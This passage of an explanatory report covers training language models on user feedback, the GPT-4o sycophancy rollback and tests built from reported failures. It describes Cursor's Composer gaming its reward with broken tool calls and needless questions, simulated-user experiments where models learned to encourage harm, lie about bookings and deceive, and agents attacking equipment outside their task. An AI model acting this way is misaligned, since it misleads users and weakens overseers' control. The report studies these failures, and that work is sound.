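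They also work out what the method would achieve in an idealised case. Suppose users choose their next message partly according to a hidden level of satisfaction r, and the model takes that message into account exactly as Bayes' rule requires. Then, averaged over the replies a user might send,

log [π(y | x, o) / π(y | x)] = r(x, y) − log Z(x, y)

so answers that gain probability tend to be the ones that satisfy users more. The match isn't exact, because the normalising term Z also depends on the answer. Nor is satisfaction the same as accuracy. If a user wrongly insists that the capital of Australia is Sydney, a deferential model will find "Canberra" less likely once it has seen the message, and the training will push it towards the error.

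The main experiment used about 14,000 real conversations, selected from WildChat because they contained feedback. These gave about 50,000 exchanges. The researchers tested four small models, including Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. The table shows Qwen3-8B's scores in per cent before training, after training on the selected conversations, and after training on the same number of random ones.

| Benchmark | Before | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
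|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard, difficult requests (mainly mathematics and code) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are small and reported without margins of error. Among the other models, the smaller Qwen3-4B improved by 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on difficult requests, and the two versions of Olmo 3, an openly published model, barely changed. The method depends on the model's ability to work out what a complaint implies, which may be why it helped some models more than others.

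Because the answers in the logs came from older OpenAI models, the trained model was learning from mistakes it might not have made itself. Training Qwen3-4B only to imitate those answers lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9% to 18.9%, so the useful information was in the users' reactions and not in the answers.

An unrelated next message does little harm. In one example, the user asks for a friendly email about a project and then for 27 times 4, and A stays close to zero for every word of the email. If the user instead asks for a formal tone, A is strongly negative for words such as "Hey" and "Quick". The model can therefore be trained on raw conversations, but it learns almost nothing when a user moves on without noticing an error.

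The researchers also tested how fast a model could adapt to a single user. After 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the trained model beat the original in over 85% of comparisons. When the simulated user's preference reversed after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted. The same language model played the user and judged the results, so real people might be less consistent. Fast adaptation is also a risk, because the method can't distinguish sincere corrections from attempts to steer the model towards unsafe answers.

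### Training on live use

Cursor trains its models on users' reactions while they work, starting with Tab, its code-completion model. Jain's *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* reports that the new version made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers accepted roughly as many suggestions as before but had fewer unwanted ones to ignore. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect the data for the next training step.

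Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how the company extended the method to Composer, a model that carries out programming tasks by reading files, running commands and editing code. Developers usually train such models on simulated tasks. They can imitate the user's computer closely, but it is much harder to imitate the person who gives the instructions and judges the result. With live use, Cursor gets the real person's reactions in this way:

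1. Cursor releases a checkpoint to people who use its Auto setting, in which the company chooses the model for them.
2. The editor records how they respond to Composer's work, usually within an hour of a suggested edit, and Cursor's software converts the responses into rewards.
3. The training system takes billions of tokens from these sessions and adjusts the model's weights.
4. Cursor runs the new version on its offline evaluations to check that it has not become clearly worse at anything.
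5. If the results are good, the new version replaces the old one and the process starts again.

A full round takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several checkpoints a day. With rounds this short, users react to the model that Cursor is training, or one almost identical to it. Reactions to an older version could keep pushing the model to change a habit it has already changed enough. Even with fresh data, the rewards are so noisy that Cursor needs large batches to make progress.

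In A/B tests with Composer 1.5, Cursor reports these changes:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edits stay in the code | +2.28% |
| Users send a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

The company reported these figures itself and did not give the number of users, the length of the test or a margin of error. The first two measures are probably close to what the training rewarded, so they show that the training reached its target but not that the code had fewer bugs. Shorter waits may also have made some users less likely to complain.

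Jackson and colleagues describe two cases of reward hacking. In one, Composer sometimes issued a broken tool call, meaning a badly formed instruction to read a file or run a command. Cursor had been discarding these examples from the training data, so they earned neither reward nor penalty. To use invented figures, if success scores +1, failure scores −1, and Composer succeeds at a certain kind of task 30% of the time, a real attempt scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, while a broken call scores 0. With this scoring, training favours the broken call on any task that Composer fails more than half the time. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

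In the other case, Composer learned to ask the user a question instead of making a risky edit, because part of its reward depended on its edits and it could not lose points for code it had not written. Asking is sometimes right, since a request may be ambiguous. But the reward function never scored a needless question lower than a risky edit, so the share of answers with edits would have kept falling steeply. Cursor noticed the fall through its monitoring and changed the reward function, after which the share stabilised.

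Both habits let Composer avoid a bad score by doing something the reward function did not score. A developer can watch for this by tracking how many answers receive no score and investigating any rise.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is easier to catch in live training than in simulation, because real users trying to get work done will object to it. But this holds only for tricks that users notice and mind. The company says it discovered the needless questions through its monitoring, not through users' complaints.

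They expect feedback to become rarer as agents work for hours before anyone looks at the result, but clearer because the user will be judging a finished piece of work. They also expect it to be harder to trace a bad result to the step that caused it. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains that a single failed tool call among hundreds hardly affects the reward for a whole task. Cursor's solution resembles that of Kleine Buening and colleagues, except that the developer supplies the message. The company inserts a short hint just before the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, calculates how the hint changes the model's probabilities, and trains the model towards the changed probabilities for that turn only.

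### How the methods compare

| Method | Feedback it uses | Time from a user's reaction to new weights | Errors it can reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings (Han and colleagues) | Hearts on 0.1% of answers | Time to collect 100,000 hearts, then one or two days | Mostly unwelcome tone |
| Rewrites (Liu and colleagues; Meta) | Messages with feedback, 26.5% of those in WildChat | Not measured, since the conversations were old | Whatever the user describes, if the rewrite gets it right |
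| User's final code (Dong and colleagues) | Code that programmers leave in place | Not published | Suggestions that programmers replace |
| Next message (Kleine Buening and colleagues) | Any exchange followed by another message | Not measured with real users | Mistakes that the next message makes clear |
| Live use (Jackson and colleagues) | Billions of tokens of use per round | About five hours | Edits that users soon undo or object to |

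Only Meta's hearts and Cursor's live training have results from A/B tests with real users. The two studies of rewriting and the study of next messages rely mainly on benchmarks scored by a language model. Dong and colleagues measured real use but published no A/B comparison. These results therefore don't show which method would help most in the same product.

Training quickly on feedback also leaves the developer less time to check whether the feedback concerns the model at all. In August 2025, faults in Anthropic's serving systems caused bad answers even though the model's weights were sound. A developer that trained on users' reactions every five hours during that period would have penalised the model for errors the servers caused.

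No method gets a direct signal from errors that users don't notice, and some methods treat those errors as successes. An answer with an unnoticed error may get a heart. Nobody complains, so there is no rewrite, and the next message is about something else, so A is near zero. If a wrong line of code stays in the file, Dong and colleagues' system trains the model to imitate it, and Cursor's may reward it.

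This can favour the worse of two habits. Suppose a kept edit scores +1 and an undone one −1, and that users undo only the errors they notice. If a share e of edits are wrong and users notice a share u of those, the average score is

1 − 2eu

An editing style that is wrong 5% of the time, with errors users always see, scores 0.90. One that is wrong 10% of the time, with errors users see only one time in five, scores 0.96. Training will move the model towards the second style, although it makes twice as many errors.

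Unnoticed errors may still become rarer if they have the same cause as errors that users report. In Meta's experiment with simulated users, all the feedback was about mathematics, but the model's score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 26.3% to 33.1%. Pointing out errors in mathematics seems to have improved the model's reasoning in science as well.

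## When training on user feedback makes a model worse

The best-documented case of user feedback making a model worse is the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI released when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said the problem arose because it had focused too much on short-term feedback. On 2 May it published a fuller account of the training and the decision to release the update.

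### The update and its withdrawal

The update combined several changes that OpenAI had tested separately and that were meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". It called this an early assessment, and neither account gives the weights of the signals or the result of retraining without the new signal.

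Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many versions of a ChatGPT update and kept the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety. In an A/B test, users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

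The offline evaluations also looked good, but none of the tests that OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could stop a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

The warning came from Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, whose members had talked with HH and found that it praised too much and tried too hard to prolong conversations. Accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, staff had identified the fault before release and managers overruled them. OpenAI released the update because the users who tried it liked it, and later called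 this "the wrong call".

- **24–25 April (Thursday and Friday):** OpenAI rolled out the update to all users.
- **26–27 April:** Staff monitored early use while users complained about the flattery. By Sunday they agreed that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the effect.
- **28 April:** OpenAI began a rollback, which took about 24 hours.

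According to OpenAI, the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

When OpenAI rolled back its April update, it returned users to a version from late March that was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering. The company kept the March version because it did not want to lose gains in mathematics, science and coding. An A/B test against that version would have measured only the flattery that the April update added.

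### How an extra signal can reverse the result

Suppose a user asks whether to put their savings into a doubtful business. One answer is candid about the risks and the other praises the idea. With invented scores, the main signal gives the candid answer 0.9 and the flattering one 0.5, while the signal trained on thumbs ratings gives them 0.3 and 0.8. The main signal keeps a weight of 1, and the table shows the totals for three weights of the thumbs signal.

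| Answer | Thumbs weight 0 | Thumbs weight 0.5 | Thumbs weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.90 | 1.05 | 1.20 |
| Flattering | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.30 |

The flattering answer wins once the thumbs weight w is greater than the candid answer's lead on the main signal divided by the flattering answer's lead on thumbs:

w > (0.9 − 0.5) / (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.8

Two changes that each look safe alone can also reverse the result when combined. Suppose better use of memory adds 0.2 to the flattering answer's score, because the answer can now mention the user's past successes. Without the thumbs signal, the candid answer still scores higher, 0.90 to 0.70. Adding the thumbs signal with a weight of 0.5 puts the flattering answer ahead, 1.10 to 1.05.

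The reversal happens first on questions where the main signal scores the competing answers almost equally. If a correct answer to a mathematics problem scores 1 on the main signal and a wrong but pleasant one scores 0, the thumbs weight would have to exceed 2 before the wrong answer scored higher overall. A model could therefore become much more flattering in personal advice while its scores in mathematics and coding stayed the same. This may be one reason why the offline evaluations looked good.

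Training a model to be pleasant can also make it less accurate, even if the training uses no user ratings. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), models trained to be warmer had error rates about 7.6 percentage points higher on ordinary questions, and 11.0 points higher when the question included one of the user's beliefs.

There are still reasons to be careful about blaming the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) points out that researchers often attribute sycophancy to training on people's preferences without testing this directly. It is also unclear how new the use of these ratings was. Willison was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using them this way for the first time, after collecting them for years. But OpenAI's first account describes the ratings as a normal part of how it shapes its models, so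 the update may have changed how it used them or how much they counted.

### Why ratings and complaints disagreed

Users' ratings helped get the update released, and their complaints got it withdrawn within days. The ratings and complaints could both be accurate, because users rate one answer at a time but often complain about a pattern across answers.

Suppose half of the plans that users describe are good, and that users give a thumbs-up to 3% of answers that praise their plan and 1% of those that criticise it. A model that praises only the good plans gets a thumbs-up on 2% of its answers. A model that praises every plan gets 3%, which is half as many again, but users can't learn from its praise whether their plan is good. To notice this, a user needs to see several answers or test the model deliberately, as one user did by asking whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea.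 The model replied that it "has potential".

Public posts also let people combine their experiences. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examines posts in which users described ChatGPT as generally too agreeable. A few (about 0.05% of the discussion) blamed training on human preferences.

Time may also matter, since OpenAI said it had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. But it has not published ratings from the days after the release, so we can't tell whether people who had liked the update changed their minds or the complaints came from others who had disliked it from the start.

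The A/B test's other favourable result, that people came back more often, is also ambiguous. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, and the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused this, since lonely people may talk to a chatbot more. Either way, these people would count as successes on a measure of daily return.

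Complaints do not always push a developer towards honesty. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, the new model was less validating, and some users complained that it was cold and that they had lost a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told employees the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

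### Experiments with simulated users

Before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what happens when a developer trains a model only to please its users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They started with an 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3 that had already been through safety training. Language models played the users and rated the answers. In each round, the researchers trained the model on the ratings with KTO, then collected new conversations with the updated model.

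They wrote 128,000 opening situations of four kinds:

| Situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| A user talks about a personal problem, such as a temptation to take drugs | To encourage the harmful behaviour |
| A user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails | To claim that the booking had worked, or talk the user out of it |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the risks and encourage it |
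| A user asks a political question | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful answers appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. In these experiments, all the simulated users rewarded bad answers. The researchers then repeated the conversations about personal problems with a mixture of users. Most of these users were independent and gave harmful encouragement low ratings, but a minority were easily influenced and liked it. Even when the minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them.

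Training on user ratings can reward a model for giving harmful encouragement to the users who like it, even if they are a small minority. Suppose 98% of users rate good advice +1 and harmful encouragement −1, and the other 2% do the reverse. Giving everyone good advice earns an average of 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96. Giving the 98% good advice and the 2% harmful encouragement earns 1.00, the highest possible score. If the minority is a share g of users, treating them differently adds 2g to the average. This gain is positive for any minority, though a real training process might not pick it up if it is very small.

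The usual safeguards worked poorly. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful answers about personal problems, but it improved the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful helped in some cases. In the booking task, the filter stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to discourage people from booking at all, for example by mentioning bad weather at their destination, which would be harder for a user to recognise as a fault.

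The researchers had no real users, and they admit that their scenario in which users ask for advice about trying something harmful was unrealistic. They argue that the results matter if even a small share of real people rate answers this way. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on real annotators' ratings led models to mislead the annotators about facts and code.

### What later experiments found

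*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) used three of the same situations with 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion weights. Half of the simulated users were easily influenced. The researchers measured how much more harmful each model's answers to these users were than its answers to the others.

In conversations with a therapy chatbot, larger models did less harm (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harm). Larger models did more harm when users asked a general chatbot about trying something harmful (+0.81) and on political questions (+0.72). When the researchers told the general chatbot that it was a therapist, the link between size and harm disappeared. Larger models seem to respond better to an explicit cue to be careful, but they are also better at noticing from someone's writing style that the person wants approval.

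In the two advice situations, asking the user a question also raised the rating, so a model could please even easily influenced users without harming them. The training method also mattered. The 2024 experiments trained models on the 10 best-rated and 10 worst-rated of 160 conversations in each round, so a rare harmful answer could enter the training if a user rated it highly. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five answers to the same request, which mostly reinforces what the model already tends to write. They argue that this preserves more of the earlier safety training. Two models without safety training became about as harmful in the therapy conversations as the smallest chat models.

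Their raters were also simulated, and a second language model agreed poorly with the ratings, so we don't know whether the results would be the same with real people.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether such training makes a model less honest in general in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*. They simulated therapy conversations, trained the model on the ones that users rated highest, and then tested it separately for deception. Before this training, the model deceived in 26.9% of cases. After supervised fine-tuning, the rate was 27.9% with no biased users, 30.5% with 10% biased users, 28.8% with 20%, and 36.5% when all users were biased.

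The researchers emphasise the rise at 10%, but the scores suggest a test of about 180 questions, so that rise would be about five answers and could easily be chance. The increase with only biased users is more convincing. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about biased users, but it comes from the same laboratory in Shanghai, so it isn't an independent check.

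### A small model that learns every night

In these experiments, the simulated users wanted the wrong thing. Kongsilp (2026) shows in *Learning through Discernment* that polite users can also mislead a model. He gave a small version of Qwen3, with 0.6 billion weights, 30 shopping tasks a day in a simulated online shop. Each night he trained it on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successful. He ran the experiment 115 times, in different versions, for up to a simulated year.

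The model initially scored 13 out of 100 for buying what the shopper had asked for. The table shows its average score after 14 days with different judges.

| Who decided which attempts were successes | Score on day 14 |
|---|---|
| The shop's true result | 63.2 |
| The simulated user, whose verdict the system read without error | 41.6 |
| The model itself | 27.0 |
| The model itself, after hearing the user's reaction | 23.1 |
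| Nobody (no training) | 14.2 |

The model trained on its own judgments averaged 55 on day 7 and then declined. Versions that were also trained on user feedback and ran for a year ended at an average of 5, below where they had started. The model trained on true results was still at 61.

Kongsilp then had a separate model read users' reactions and made the simulated users behave more like real people. After the first night, three of five runs collapsed to scores between 0 and 3. Each had trained on one to three failed attempts that ended with a user politely giving up, in words such as "thank you so much for trying to help me!" With so few lessons, one failure could make up most of the training.

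A stricter reader first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. With this reader, four of five runs stayed close to the best score for two weeks but fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60, although at most 10% of their lessons were failures. They had only about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 for the model that learned from true results. Kongsilp does not know whether having so few lessons caused the decline.

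He also tested models in customer service, where the simulated customer could not see whether the agent had really changed a booking or order. Customers sincerely thanked the agent for work it had not done, and 80% of the conversations it learned from were failures. After learning from customers' thanks, a model with 1.7 billion weights completed 4% of test tasks, down from 23%. Its score also fell, to 13%, when it learned only from true successes, and with three runs of each kind the gap between 4% and 13% could be chance. The difference was clearest in airline tasks, where the model completed 35% after learning from true successes and 2% after learning from customers' thanks.

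These results all come from very small models. In the shop, the models learned little beyond completing a purchase instead of browsing until time ran out. A larger model might judge itself better, and a harder skill might develop or decay differently.

### When real users expose a bad habit

Cursor's argument that real users expose reward hacking is most convincing when the user can check the result and needs it to be right. A programmer whose program does not run meets both conditions. Kongsilp's simulated shoppers also met them when they reacted plainly to what the model had bought. Their verdicts kept every failed attempt out of the training, and three of five runs reached scores of 54 to 61, although the model learned from at most seven attempts in 14 days.

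The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), on a system that recommends videos in the Chinese app Kuaishou, similarly claims that real users' behaviour is less open to reward hacking than a reward model's predictions. In the report's A/B test, time spent in the app rose slightly more with user signals (0.299%) than with the reward model (0.269%), but the number of accounts that users followed rose much less (2.0% compared with 7.3%). These figures do not measure reward hacking, and more time in an app may not be good for its users.

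Real users judge answers poorly when they can't see the outcome, as in the failed bookings, or when they want an answer that harms them, such as flattery or encouragement to take a risk. More ratings from the same people would not correct either problem, because those ratings would be wrong in the same direction.

Later ratings might correct some of these errors. In *Who's in Charge?*, users gave high ratings to conversations in which Claude risked making their moral judgements or personal decisions for them, but below-average ratings when they seemed to have acted on what it told them. Users who had acted on false beliefs, however, still rated the conversations favourably.

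A reward model trained on broader principles does not fully solve the problem either. The same researchers tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On prompts written for the test, it sometimes preferred the answer more likely to distort the user's beliefs or decisions.

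## How a confirmed failure changes the product, the tests and the next model

Developers rarely fix a confirmed failure in one step. They start with the fastest remedy, which usually leaves the cause in place, and work on slower ones over the following weeks or months. OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 GPT-4o update within days, but it did not release GPT-5, which it had trained to flatter less, until 7 August, 101 days after the rollback began.

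### Remedies from fastest to slowest

| Remedy | When users benefit | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the system prompt | Within hours | The habit in the weights, which can return wherever the instruction is missing |
| Rollback | Within about a day | Faults in the earlier version, and whatever caused the new one |
| Adding a test | When it stops a faulty release | The model that users already have |
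| Removing a reward signal | After the next training run | The current weights, and examples of the habit in the training data |
| Filtering the training data | After the next training run | The current weights, and examples the filter does not recognise |
| Training a new model | After months | Any cause that the developer has not found |

Changing the system prompt is fast because it only means editing text. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's safety tests, says that such changes affect a model's answers less than further training does. A new instruction can also cause a new fault. Anthropic's word limits for Opus 4.7 were applied to two older models as well, and they lowered Opus 4.6's score on one test. Anthropic has since told its engineers to limit any change meant for one model to that model.

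A rollback helps only as much as the earlier version was better. The March version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored also flattered users, so the company changed that version's system prompt too.

Once a developer knows the cause of a failure, removing a reward signal or filtering data may take little work, but neither changes a model that has finished training. A new test doesn't change any model, and it prevents the failure from coming back only if the developer is willing to delay a release that fails it.

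### The creature words from start to finish

OpenAI needed several of these remedies for its models' overuse of the words "goblin" and "gremlin". The company was not alarmed when use of "goblin" rose 175% after GPT-5.1, and in its account it describes no further step until GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026 and the numbers rose again.

This time the staff looked at where the words appeared, which led them to the Nerdy style. With 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", that style had a rate of mentions

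(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

times the rate in all other answers. The style's system prompt, which asked for an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise" mentor, explained part of the difference. It didn't explain why the words became more common from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training.

For each task, the staff used Codex to help compare the scores of answers the model wrote during RL that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with the scores of those that did not. If they had compared answers across tasks, a few tasks about fantasy games could have produced the pattern. The reward signal for the Nerdy style gave higher scores to answers with the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets, compared with about half expected by chance if the words had not affected the score. This percentage measures how widespread the preference was, but not how strong.

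OpenAI had used this signal only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But as mentions rose during training in answers with the prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without it. The same weights produce both kinds of answer, so training that makes a word more likely in one setting can make it more likely in others.

Reusing the model's answers could then reinforce the habit. Developers often include a model's own output in the SFT data. If some of those answers mention goblins, the next model learns to mention them more often and supplies more such examples for the model after it. If each round of reuse raised the frequency by half (an invented rate), four rounds would multiply it by about five, even if the developer had removed the original reward signal after the first round. When OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin".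 Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy style in mid-March, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4's answers dropped. If former users of the style then saw goblins mentioned as often as everyone else did, about a third of the mentions would have remained.

OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered the training data too late for GPT-5.5, which had already started training. It never offered the Nerdy style with GPT-5.5, but the model still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had outside that style. For Codex, OpenAI therefore relied on an instruction. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, the instruction prohibited talk of goblins and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". Outsiders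 could read it because it was in a file that OpenAI had published with Codex's code, as Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* explains.

OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for people who liked the creatures. The command can work only because the habit is still in GPT-5.5's weights. The company's account dates from 29 April 2026, too early to show whether a model trained from the start without the reward signal would still have the habit.

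### Turning a report into a test

Training a new model or changing the product can undo a repair, so the developer also needs a test that would catch the failure if it came back.

1. **Isolate the case.** Cut the reported conversation down to the shortest version that still produces the failure, and remove anything that identifies the user.
2. **Write a pass criterion.** Someone who has never seen the report should be able to apply it. "The answer mentions no creature unless the request is about one" works better than "the answer sounds natural".
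3. **Check both versions.** The faulty version has to fail and the repaired one has to pass. If the faulty version passes, the test isn't measuring the reported failure.
4. **Run the test on every release.**

One run is rarely enough for the third step, because a model can answer the same request differently each time. Suppose the faulty version mentions a creature in 5% of answers and the repaired one in 0.1%. A single answer from the faulty version will pass 95% of the time. If the developer collects 100 answers and allows no mentions, the faulty version passes only 0.6% of the time, but the repaired one fails 9.5% of the time. Allowing one mention works better overall, because the faulty version then passes 3.7% of the time and the repaired one fails 0.5% of the time.

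The false alarms add up as the developer collects tests. With 200 tests of this kind, a sound release would fail about one if each test allowed one mention, and about 19 if the tests allowed no mentions. Staff who see 19 false alarms at every release will probably start to ignore them.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test made from user reports. The test uses de-identified ChatGPT conversations in which users flagged a factual error by an earlier model. OpenAI measures whether the new model makes any error and whether it repeats the flagged one. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was much less likely to repeat the flagged ones.

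Part of such a gain can come from how the developer chose the questions. If two models each get 10% of all questions wrong, and their errors are independent, then on a set made up only of the first model's errors, the first will do very badly and the second will get about 90% right, although they are equally good. The flagged conversations came from users of earlier models, so this may account for some of Astra's lead. For the same reason, OpenAI warns that error rates on this test are much higher than in ordinary use.

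OpenAI also based a test on its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents had been working on very hard computer security exercises, in which a model must break into a target and retrieve a hidden text. For the new test, OpenAI took some of the hardest exercises and hid a second text in the surrounding equipment, which a model could get only by attacking something outside its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the usual safeguards, mounted a substantial attack on this equipment in 55.4% of attempts. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem in 1.3% of attempts. OpenAI says it did not train Astra on this test or on imitations of the incident, which makes the result more persuasive. It also cautions that the test covers only two planted shortcuts and can't show that Astra would respect every limit.

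### Having a model write the tests

Writing tests by hand takes time, so researchers have tried to automate it. In *Conv-to-Bench*, dos Santos, Castro and colleagues (2026) did this with programming requests from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. They used software to find 56,680 conversations that were probably about programming and drew 1,000 of them at random. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, confirmed that 545 were about programming. It combined each user's requests from the whole conversation into one instruction and discarded instructions that were too vague or depended on missing files, which left 387 tasks.

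The model then looked for messages in which the user reacted to an answer, and wrote a checklist of yes-or-no questions for each task. The checklists contain 2,851 questions, of which 2,595 come from the users' instructions and only 256 (9%) from their feedback. A language model answers the questions for each new response. With nᵢ questions for task i, and y equal to 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, the task's score is

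Sᵢ = (y₁ + y₂ + … + yₙᵢ) / nᵢ

and the overall score is the average over all tasks. This is a sensible way to compare models, but it can hide a failure that has come back. If a checklist has seven questions from the instruction and one from a complaint, a model that repeats the very error the user complained about can still score 87.5%. A developer who wants to prevent that error would have to treat the eighth question as a separate test.

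Human experts checked 488 verdicts by each of three LLM judges. Agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.705 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.649 for GPT-5 Mini and 0.464 for an older open model. All three were better at recognising that a response met a requirement than that it did not, which is a weakness in a test meant to find failures.

To see whether the questions from feedback were useful, dos Santos and colleagues ranked small coding models with and without them. They compared the rankings with those of BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks that 20 people took a year to build. The measure was Spearman's correlation,

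ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's places in the two rankings. It equals 1 when the rankings are identical.

With Gemini as judge and BigCodeBench's short written instructions as the comparison, the rank correlation ρ was 1.000 with or without the feedback questions. With GPT-5 Mini as judge, it was 0.943 without them and 0.886 with them. The published statistics imply that these comparisons covered only six models, so the drop from 0.943 to 0.886 amounts to swapping one more pair of neighbours in the ranking. The researchers found no consistent improvement from feedback and recommend using the instructions alone, but their data are too limited to show that feedback makes a test worse.

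Agreement with BigCodeBench is also a questionable goal for the feedback questions. They are most valuable when they test something BigCodeBench does not cover, and such questions could lower the correlation. It would be better to check whether the questions predict which errors users report in the next model, but nobody seems to have tried this.

### Which promised tests now exist

In its first account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to broaden its tests and let more users try a model before release. On 2 May 2025, it made more specific promises to add sycophancy tests to its release checks and to treat behaviour problems, including hallucination and deception, as reasons to block a release even when the A/B test looked good. It also planned an "alpha" phase for some releases, in which volunteers would try the model early.

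OpenAI has since published results from several tests that respond to known failures.

| Failure | Test | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Scores on fixed conversations, and its frequency in an A/B test | August 2025 |
| Users' emotional reliance on the chatbot | A fixed set of conversations, later joined by long conversations with simulated users | October 2025 and March 2026 |
| Calculator hacking and needless requests for confirmation | Counts in replayed conversations | March 2026 |
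| Factual errors that users flagged | Whether a new model makes the same error | September 2026 |
| The attack on Hugging Face | Planted shortcuts outside the assigned task | September 2026 |

On the sycophancy test, where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast version 0.052 and its slower reasoning version 0.040. In an early A/B test, the fast version gave sycophantic answers 69% less often to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

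OpenAI had also trained GPT-5 with a sycophancy score as a reward signal. This targets the fault directly but makes the test less independent. If the same grader, or a similar one, produced both the reward and the test score, the test would also miss any flattery the grader missed in training. The A/B test is a stronger check because it used real conversations, but OpenAI does not specify who or what judged the answers.

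OpenAI kept the part of its promise about testing for sycophancy, and had a test within about three months. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the test is still in use. The baseline safety tests in the March 2026 report on GPT-5.4 Thinking include emotional reliance but no score for sycophancy. OpenAI may still run the test internally, but readers of the report can't see whether the model has become more flattering.

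OpenAI has improved its tests for emotional reliance over time. In August 2025, it wrote that the problem was hard to measure, partly because it seemed to be rare. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the company consulted more than 170 mental health experts and created new test sets for its October update. It later added tests in which simulated users keep the conversation going, because some problems appear only after many exchanges. In these tests, it checks every answer the model gives, not just the last.

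Evidence that a test has stopped a release is scarcer. By September 2026, OpenAI had alignment tests that could block even its own staff from using a new model. These tests cover behaviour such as a model getting round its restrictions, so they don't show that a bad sycophancy score alone would delay ChatGPT's next version.

Anthropic's promised tests concern the product more than the model. The company plans to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt more broadly because the word limits had passed a smaller set of tests. By April 2026, it had already built tools that make such changes easier to review.

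### Replaying past conversations

A test made from a reported failure checks whether the model still fails on that known case, but not how often it will fail in ordinary use. To estimate that, Williams and colleagues had new models write fresh final answers to old conversations, the same method they used to forecast calculator hacking. Automated graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the answers. The project covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

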